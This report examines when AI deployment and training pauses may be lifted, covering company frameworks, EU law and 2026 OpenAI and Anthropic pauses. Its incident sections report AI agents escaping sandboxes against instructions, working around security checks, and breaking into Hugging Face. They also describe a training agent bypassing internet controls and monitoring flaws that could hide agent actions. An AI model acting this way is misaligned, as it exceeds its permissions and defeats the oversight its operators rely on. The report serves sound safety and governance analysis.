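# Criteria for Lifting AI Deployment Pauses

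## What is an AI deployment pause, and what does lifting one involve?

An AI deployment pause is a temporary stop or restriction on the use of an AI system for safety reasons. It may affect the public or the staff of the company that built the system. Every pause has a trigger, which is an event or measured level that sets it off. For example, the system might destroy someone's data, or an evaluation might show that it can do more than its developer had prepared for. Engineers then propose a fix, and someone has to decide whether the system may return. A resumption criterion is a condition that must be met before it does.

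Premature resumption, which means restarting before the cause of the pause has been removed or adequately contained, exposes people to the same harm again. Waiting too long also harms people, though they are harder to count. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI developers, points out that shutting down a model can break the products that other firms have built on it, and that in some industries people could die as a result. Companies and governments imposed and lifted several pauses in 2026 with little guidance. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

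### What a pause can stop

The simplest kind of pause is withdrawing a model that the public already uses. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues, who describe both cases, worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on each one.

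A developer can withdraw a model partly by blocking particular users, capping the number of requests per hour, switching off a feature such as web browsing, or forbidding high-stakes uses. It can also use these restrictions to restore access in steps, starting each step only after the previous one has gone well. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the developer no longer controls access, and such restrictions are largely unenforceable. This probably explains why Meta's safety policy, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), set out how the company would pause development but did not address withdrawing a deployed model.

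Developers also use their own models, often well before release, and can suspend this internal deployment without any outsider noticing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company cut off its staff's access to a model that had been getting around the limits of its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), then restored limited access after testing new safeguards.

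A delayed release withholds a model that the public has never had. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Nobody's business depends on an unreleased model, so people lose only the benefits they would have had from it. But there is no record of public use, so the evidence has to come from tests and from what the developer's own staff have seen.

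A hold on training stops a model's development rather than its use, so strictly speaking it is not a deployment pause. But a model can do damage during training, before anyone deploys it. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, and developers often let the model run code and use tools while training it this way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this as a reason for caution, stating that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before deployment at its "High" level of capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not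 the company plans a release.

Ending a training hold, like restoring a suspended product, depends on whether there is now enough evidence to proceed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment" (the model behaving as people intend), and cleared other halted work one job at a time. The decision is, if anything, harder for training, because a resumed run may produce a model more capable than any the testers examined, whereas a suspended assistant returns as the same system with a repair.

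*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of development pauses, shows why a safe pause can still be too short. Suppose the hazard, or risk per month, is *w* when the pause begins, and safety research reduces it at a rate *m*. After *v* months the hazard is *w*e^(−*mv*). Since the hazard only falls during the pause, it stays under a chosen ceiling throughout if and only if it starts there. But capabilities start growing again when the pause ends, so the pause must also last long enough to keep the hazard under the ceiling after work resumes. In the paper's worked scenario, twelve months of safety research are not enough if the developer then returns to its usual division of effort between safety and everything else.

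### The fix and the evidence for it

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of a harm, from remediation, which repairs the fault behind it. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, disabling their account is containment, and retraining the model so that it no longer helps is remediation. A pause is a form of containment, so anyone who proposes lifting one is in effect claiming that remediation has worked, or at least that some lighter containment is now enough.

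The proposed fix is often a safeguard, which is any measure that reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, such as monitoring or limiting access. A common one is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks potentially harmful requests or outputs. Users try to get around safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model gives an answer the safeguards should have prevented. A classifier trained on one known jailbreak may catch it but miss similar ones. Testing the fix against the attack that triggered the pause is therefore necessary, but passing that test is only weak evidence that the fix works.

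Red-teaming goes further by having testers try to make the system or its safeguards fail by any route they can find. These testers can be AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments. Testers also have to check that the repair has not introduced a new fault.

A safety case then combines the results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers only that use, so a case that an assistant is safe for programmers who keep backups does not extend to a hospital's records. Aviation and nuclear power have a more rigorous tradition of safety cases. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that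 matching that rigour is difficult because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

### Who stops a system and who repairs it

A company can pause its own system, and a regulator can order a pause where a statute gives it the power. A government may also use a law written for another purpose. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, citing a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Perez, access returned in stages after the company trained a classifier to counter the bypass.

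The party that stops an AI system sometimes does not know what it has stopped. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and shut out an intrusion without knowing that the intruders were OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

This division of labour complicates the restart. An authority that orders a pause may lack the access or skill to check the repair, while the developer has both but also has a financial stake in the result. O'Brien and colleagues note that contracts promising customers a minimum of uninterrupted service can push a developer towards restoring a dangerous model, and they advise developers to write exceptions into such contracts beforehand. If the authority has not specified what would satisfy it, the developer's engineers also have to guess what to fix.

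### The four parts of a lifting rule

A usable rule for ending a pause must specify what to measure, what level the measurement must reach, how long it must stay there, and who judges whether these conditions are met.

Whether a pause is lifted can depend entirely on what the criterion measures. Suppose a company pauses a model because the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, then adds a classifier that blocks requests for such help. Within a week, the classifier might meet a criterion based on the share of attacks blocked, but it will never meet one based on the model's underlying ability, because it doesn't change that ability.

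A threshold that works well for triggering a pause can be a poor criterion for lifting it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an automatic limit cuts off most users when 3% of a model's answers are unsatisfactory. One copy of the model turns out to have been hijacking requests meant for other copies, in order to get more computing power. The 3% limit worked as an alarm, but it would be nearly useless as a condition for resuming deployment, because the rate could fall back below 3% while the tendency to seize resources remained. In the scenario, the company keeps the model shut down and presses the industry to hold back comparable models until someone has designed a test for that tendency.

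A rule may state the level it requires as a number or only in words. The same paper calls for an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that is demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure, but two careful reviewers could apply that standard to the same test results and disagree about whether the model meets it.

A persistence requirement sets how long, or over how much use, a condition must hold before it counts as met. It is meant to catch rare faults and to keep a short period that was free of failures by chance from being mistaken for a fix.

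The remaining question is who decides when to lift a pause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic also kept the decision for itself. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the company postponed training its next model in November 2026 and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. By contrast, one option that O'Brien and colleagues list is a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves redeployment. Perez uses the term "epistemic standing" for whose knowledge counts in the decision to stop a system, and it applies equally well to the decision to restart one.

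### One fault, two restart dates

A hypothetical case shows how much these choices matter. A coding assistant runs commands on its users' computers. When users ask it to tidy up a project, it sometimes deletes files outside the project's folder. The company suspends it on 1 March after several people lose work. By 10 March, engineers have added a check that blocks any deletion outside the folder unless the user confirms it. The company is considering two rules for restarting the assistant.

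| | Replay rule | Trial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Wrongful deletions in 10,000 recorded sessions, rerun with the fix | The same, then wrongful deletions in live use by 200 volunteers who keep backups |
| Level | None | None |
| Duration | One clean run | 30 clean days in a row; any wrongful deletion sets the count back to zero |
| Judge | The company's head of safety | An outside reviewer |

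The rerun finishes on 12 March without a single wrongful deletion. Under the replay rule the assistant is back on 13 March.

Under the trial rule, the volunteers start work that day and together run about 2,000 sessions a day. On 27 March the assistant deletes one volunteer's photographs. The project folder contained a shortcut to a folder elsewhere on the disk, and the new check had treated the files in that folder as part of the project. The engineers fix the check and restart the count on 1 April, and the assistant completes thirty days without an incident on 30 April. The reviewer spends a week examining the record, and the assistant returns on 7 May, 55 days later than under the replay rule. The live trial and its persistence requirement account for 48 of those days, and the outside review accounts for the other seven.

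The shortcut fault appeared once in about 30,000 sessions. A replay of 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would miss a fault that rare about seven times in ten (e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.72). If the public runs 300,000 sessions a day, about ten users a day would have lost their files after a restart on 13 March. The fault rate is very rough, though, because it is based on a single event.

But if the shortcut fault had never existed, the trial rule would still have kept the assistant from everyone until 18 April, 36 days longer than the replay rule, and the delay would have added only confidence. Some users would meanwhile have moved to a competitor's assistant that has no check on deletions. Whoever chooses between the rules in March does not know whether a second fault exists.

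## What do company frameworks, laws and proposals require before a pause ends?

AI developers' own rules are far more specific about what starts a pause than about what ends one, and so is EU law. A company whose rules don't specify what ends a pause can set those conditions after the pause has begun to cost it money.

### OpenAI's halt clause

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, tied to the risk of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new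 kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI sets indicative scores on automated tests in advance, but bases its final decision on all the evidence.

At the High level, OpenAI may not release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This clause is nearly identical for all three kinds of capability and stops both training and deployment. Read literally, it lets work restart once the company has specified the safeguards, even if it has not built them. A separate passage closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during the development of a Critical model. Neither this passage nor the High-level rule defines "sufficiently".

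OpenAI's staff compile a report to help judge whether safeguards are sufficient. It lists the safeguards against each way the harm could happen and estimates the remaining risk. The company's Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of use. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. No outsider has to agree at any stage, and OpenAI arranges outside testing only when it considers this warranted and feasible.

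The framework gives less guidance on models already in use. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards. It does not promise to withdraw the model, so the framework sets no condition for bringing one back. A repaired model might still need a new report, because the framework applies to updated deployments whose risks no existing report addresses.

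A competitor's conduct can loosen these requirements. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and that part of the assessment requires no public notice.

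### Anthropic's abandoned pledge and Google's conditional one

Anthropic used to have a firmer rule. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and committed the company to pause development if those measures were not ready. The pause would therefore have ended once they were ready.

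Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to more than two years' experience with the policy and promised more transparency and accountability in its decision-making. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, centers on a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports. It also includes a procedure for external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Outsiders can therefore read the company's argument for going ahead, and perhaps a reviewer's opinion of it, but can no longer compare the safeguards Anthropic has in place with a list of required ones.

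In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi interpreted the new version of the policy as Anthropic giving up hard barriers to release and relying on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought it better for Anthropic to drop the barriers openly than to breach them silently later.

People disagree about how firm Anthropic's old pledge to pause was. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. Another replied that this was more than an impression, since Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times.

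Even under its old policy, Anthropic could change its own requirements. In May 2025, according to its revision log, it amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. The change may have been a sensible clarification, but it shows that a company that writes its own safeguard standard can end a pause by either meeting the standard or revising it.

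Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, uses alert thresholds to warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. If the available safeguards look inadequate, Google "may" put deployment or development on hold until it can apply adequate ones, so even starting a pause is discretionary. Before general release, one of Google's governance bodies must accept a safety case showing that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. Google also warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This gives Google more room than OpenAI has, because Google doesn't have to announce that it is relaxing a safeguard or keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer that prompted the change.

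### What EU law adds

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (one that can perform many tasks). A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article contains no condition for the model's return and makes no allowance for what competitors are doing.

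The article gives no procedure for ending a restriction, but it does give one for avoiding it. The Commission may begin a structured dialogue with the company before making a request. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU), the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission could perhaps also end a restriction by treating binding commitments as the criteria for resumption, but the article does not mention this.

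The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, includes a procedure for resuming after a pause. A signatory that finds a model's systemic risk unacceptable has to take measures such as withholding the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards. It then repeats the risk assessment and may proceed if the result is acceptable. However, the signatory writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

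OpenAI sets out its version of those criteria in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a separate step for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. When OpenAI published the document in May 2026, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's criteria under the European rules therefore probably depend on the same undefined standard.

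| | What starts a pause | What ends it | Who decides | Can a competitor's conduct loosen the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical capability halts development; High capability blocks release | Safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", or that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive; the board can reverse | Yes, with public notice and safeguards above the competitor's |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | The company's own judgement of the risk | No fixed list of safeguards | Anthropic, with a procedure for external review | Yes; the pledge no longer holds without a significant lead |
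| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | An alert threshold, if available safeguards look inadequate | "Adequate" safeguards | Google's governance bodies | Yes; adoption may depend on other developers |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A request from the Commission | Not stated | The Commission | No provision for it |

### Is OpenAI's exit condition circular?

In July 2026 a critic on an AI safety forum argued that OpenAI's halt clause is circular. OpenAI must stop until it has safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it has never published that standard. The company could therefore follow its whole procedure, including every committee review, and outsiders would learn nothing about whether the model was safe. The critic asked developers to publish their criteria before deciding whether a model meets them. OpenAI had just restored staff access to a model that had circumvented its sandbox, and the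 critic saw this as a decision to resume without a formal standard.

The framework's text supports the complaint. An appendix lists safeguards and ways of testing them only for models at the High level, and the list of security practices also covers only that level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about that version, had already pointed out that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

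OpenAI's clause is better described as unfinished than circular, because the company left a term undefined and can define it at any time. The problem is that OpenAI had to do so while a model was waiting. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra.

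On 18 August OpenAI set out conditions for restarting research work on its systems. Engineers had to isolate high-risk jobs so that a single breach would not give a model unauthorised access to the internet. Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. An auditor with access could check whether a job meets these conditions. But OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment it needed before restarting its largest training run.

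OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) comes closest to supplying the Critical standard. It requires safeguards against two routes to serious harm from a model with Critical cyber capabilities. First, the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from end to end. Second, to guard against the model acting without authorisation, OpenAI requires a very high standard of alignment and a second layer of defence that can rapidly detect and contain harmful actions.

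These requirements are more informative than the phrase "Critical standard". A reviewer could use them to reject a safety case that dealt only with malicious users, but not to decide how often the safeguards may fail, because OpenAI gives no thresholds for "robustly", "very high" or "rapidly". The critic had asked for the criteria to come before the decision, but OpenAI published them in the same announcement in which it classed Astra as Critical and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release.

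OpenAI has also made more decisions depend on written evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but does not appear to have published a new version. The company has therefore said when it needs evidence and what that evidence should cover, but not how good it must be.

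### Does any framework give a number for resuming?

The same critic reported searching developers' frameworks, comparisons of those frameworks, research on safety cases and the EU Code, with an AI model's help, and finding no numerical requirement for resuming. Every figure that a developer had committed to in advance was for the level of capability that would force it to act. The critic allowed one exception, the research organisation RAND's scale of five security levels for protecting model weights, which applies only to theft.

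This is one author's finding from an informal search, and a document that neither the critic nor the AI model found could contain a counterexample. The finding does hold for OpenAI. The *Preparedness Framework* promises that the company will identify, for each safeguard, a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" for it to reach. The framework sets no such thresholds. Its appendix only suggests things to measure, including how many resources a tester needs to break a safeguard, what share of harmful behaviour a monitor catches, and how long engineers take to block a newly discovered jailbreak.

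OpenAI's later announcements report many test results but no required scores. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but without a pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have held back Astra's release.

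OpenAI committed to one operational time limit in August. If its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot conclusively dismiss it within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is precise, but it covers when to pause rather than when to resume, which fits the pattern the critic described.

OpenAI once came closer to having a measurable criterion for ending a pause. The *Preparedness Framework*'s change log refers to an earlier practice of rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. The test that showed a model to be dangerous could therefore also show that the safeguards had brought it back below the threshold. In 2025 OpenAI called this practice "flawed" and began assessing each safeguard separately instead. The change was probably right, because a model that has learned to refuse will score badly on a test of dangerous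 skills even if a jailbreak can immediately restore them. But the new approach produces several kinds of evidence with no common scale, and OpenAI has not published a rule for combining them.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), designed a scheme in which resumption is a formal step and in which competitors stop too. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
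2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models.
4. The developer investigates the capability and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, the developer stops training and fine-tuning the model, does not deploy it, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and stops publishing related research. It also isolates the model, tries to find out why it failed, and works on making it safer. The authors wanted such pauses to be rare. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that leading developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

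Alaga and Schuett distinguish a danger threshold, which starts a pause, from a safety threshold, which ends it, and they suggest that the safety threshold should be stricter. Engineers call this kind of gap hysteresis, and it keeps small changes from repeatedly starting and ending the pause.

The two thresholds are easy to compare only if they use the same measure. A classifier added during the pause does not change the model's underlying ability, so the developer must either rerun the original test with the classifier in place or measure the classifier itself. OpenAI gave up the first method, and under the second, "stricter" no longer has an obvious meaning. Alaga and Schuett do not define adequate safety for any particular capability, so someone else would have to do that to complete the resumption rule.

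The proposal has four versions, which differ mainly in who can make developers comply. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself when to pause and resume, and only public pressure restrains it. In the second version, developers agree collectively on the conditions, and if the agreement is a binding contract, a developer that breaks it could be liable to the others. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty, which would allow a regulator to supervise the restart.

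Each version addresses a weakness in the previous one but creates a new difficulty. Voluntary pausing needs no new institution, but a developer that resumes early gains an advantage over those that wait. A collective agreement reduces that advantage, but competitors that jointly agree to stop work may violate antitrust law, which the paper describes as one of the main obstacles. An auditor could pass on news of a failure, which may ease that problem because the developers need not deal directly with each other. A law would bind developers that refuse to join, but only within its jurisdiction.

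### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for something similar. According to 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on AI development and states what developers must achieve before exceeding it. Developers would commit to staying below the limit until then. His proposal restricts development rather than deployment, but unlike OpenAI's halt clause, it includes an exit condition written before anyone reaches the limit.

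The proposed limit would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *N* words (or parts of words) in a test text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value.

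Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, then endorsed the idea in a joint post. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other systems can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They argue that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones.

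Perplexity has problems as a trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The exit condition is even less developed, since reports of the proposal give no required level of monitorability. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

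### The case for discretion

Alaga and Schuett give good reasons for leaving some conditions to discretion, even though their own scheme depends on thresholds. They consider the danger threshold one of the hardest parts to define. If it is too low, developers will keep pausing for no good reason, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will not trigger a pause. They leave the values to further research. A safety threshold is at least as hard to define, because whoever sets it has to anticipate the repair for a fault that nobody has seen yet.

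Setting a numerical threshold too early can also do harm. Suppose a developer commits to resuming deployment once its classifier blocks 95% of known jailbreaks. Engineers might tune the classifier to those attacks, reach 96%, and feel entitled to resume even though a tester had found a new attack that always works. A reviewer with discretion could refuse, or could end the pause early if the classifier blocked only 94% but the failures all turned out to be harmless.

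These arguments justify some room for judgement, but not keeping the criteria secret or giving the final decision to the company that loses money during the pause. A developer could publish what it will measure and the result it expects to require, while keeping the right to depart from that level if it explains why. OpenAI already accepts a duty to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor, and it could extend that duty to any decision to resume that departs from its published criteria. An outside reviewer would then have a definite claim to examine, and the developer could still respond to evidence it had not foreseen.

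## How did OpenAI and Anthropic end their own pauses in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work on their own models in 2026 and later restarted most of it. Neither company's framework specified how strong the evidence for a restart had to be. In every case, the company that stopped the work also decided when to resume it. Most of these pauses stopped training or testing, and only some stopped anyone from using a model.

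### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The first episode was OpenAI's pause of an internal deployment, in which staff had limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave examples of what went wrong. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's rules and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post there. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was solving. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and openly said so. Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's existing tests had not detected the new behaviour.

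OpenAI suspended access and changed the model and the system around it. Engineers turned the failures they had seen into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. They also built a monitor that tracks the whole session, because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. If the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to evade a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user, who wants the task finished, can then look into the alert and decide whether to let the work continue.

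To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It did not publish the number of replays or the share caught, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI also acknowledged that the replays were imperfect because the model did not always repeat the same misbehaviour.

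OpenAI's low-severity rating is debatable for some of the misses. In one, the model tried to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason, and failed. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end in the environment it was using, but the command timed out. Neither attempt did any harm, but OpenAI did not explain whether it graded what the model did or what it attempted. A reviewer who graded attempts might have rated the second one more severe.

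OpenAI restored limited staff access to the model several weeks before it disclosed the episode on 20 July, so outsiders learned about the pause, the evidence and the restart all at once. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access, but did not give the pause's start or end date.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, began checking OpenAI's monitoring the next day. Each sent one researcher to the company from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions.

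The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, which probably includes the monitoring OpenAI relied on when it restored access to the long-horizon model. A replay of past failures would expose a flaw like these only if the model had already used it. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards when it spoke to the two organisations, which had not verified the patches. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information. The summary came out on 22 October, three months after OpenAI disclosed the restart.

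### OpenAI's August pauses

Two events triggered the next pauses. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and on 7 August, OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI cited both when explaining why it had slowed down, but it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026).

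The reason for a pause affects what could resolve it. Engineers can fix the flaw that let agents out of a test environment, but a pause caused by Astra's capabilities can end only when the safeguards around the model are strong enough.

OpenAI could have stopped sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's own technical report on the break-in, which showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

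OpenAI stopped several things at different times:

- Straight after the break-in, it stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
- From 7 August, it paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, as OpenAI announced that day.
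- It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run.

These were mainly training pauses, though OpenAI also restricted internal use of Astra and delayed its public release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", but telling the government about a delay does not give it a say in when the delay ends.

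OpenAI quickly restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed the halted research jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others first had to move to better-isolated environments, starting with safety and alignment research. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting. Reviewing jobs individually let OpenAI resume low-risk work before deciding on the rest, and it gave each job conditions that an engineer could check. However, the new monitoring required substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of what the monitored models used.

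OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended. It had used the time to harden its research environments, red-team them and extend its monitoring, but it did not publish any test result that it required before restarting training.

The largest run is more revealing because OpenAI explained what it was waiting for before it decided. On 18 August, it was running smaller-scale training and tests to examine the model's behaviour, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had done so after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and described the delay as time spent setting a higher standard for the training environment. This explanation covers the safeguards but not what the smaller runs had shown about alignment.

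OpenAI did publish alignment results in the same announcement, as part of its case for releasing Astra. Besides the tests of refusals and cheating, OpenAI examined what Astra did after an automatic reviewer had rejected one of its actions, and found that it never tried to get around the rejection. These results are encouraging for the version OpenAI was about to release, but they are only indirect evidence about the more capable future versions that the held-back runs were meant to produce.

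OpenAI also concluded from retrospective tests that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had been running in an evaluation without those safeguards, so this result supports releasing a product with them more than it supports restarting research on models without them.

By 1 September, OpenAI had restarted its largest run and cleared Astra for release, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It planned to restore the riskiest abilities in stages, giving access to advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and then to a wider set of defenders.

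### The September incident and the October restart

Three weeks later, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got onto the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The agent's task was to find information about a person using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found and used a gap in the network controls to send questions to a public chatbot.

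News reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's report, as Business Standard quotes it, gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a later OpenAI account that training restarted on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which fits 20 September. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days. The earlier date is probably a typing error that dropped the zero.

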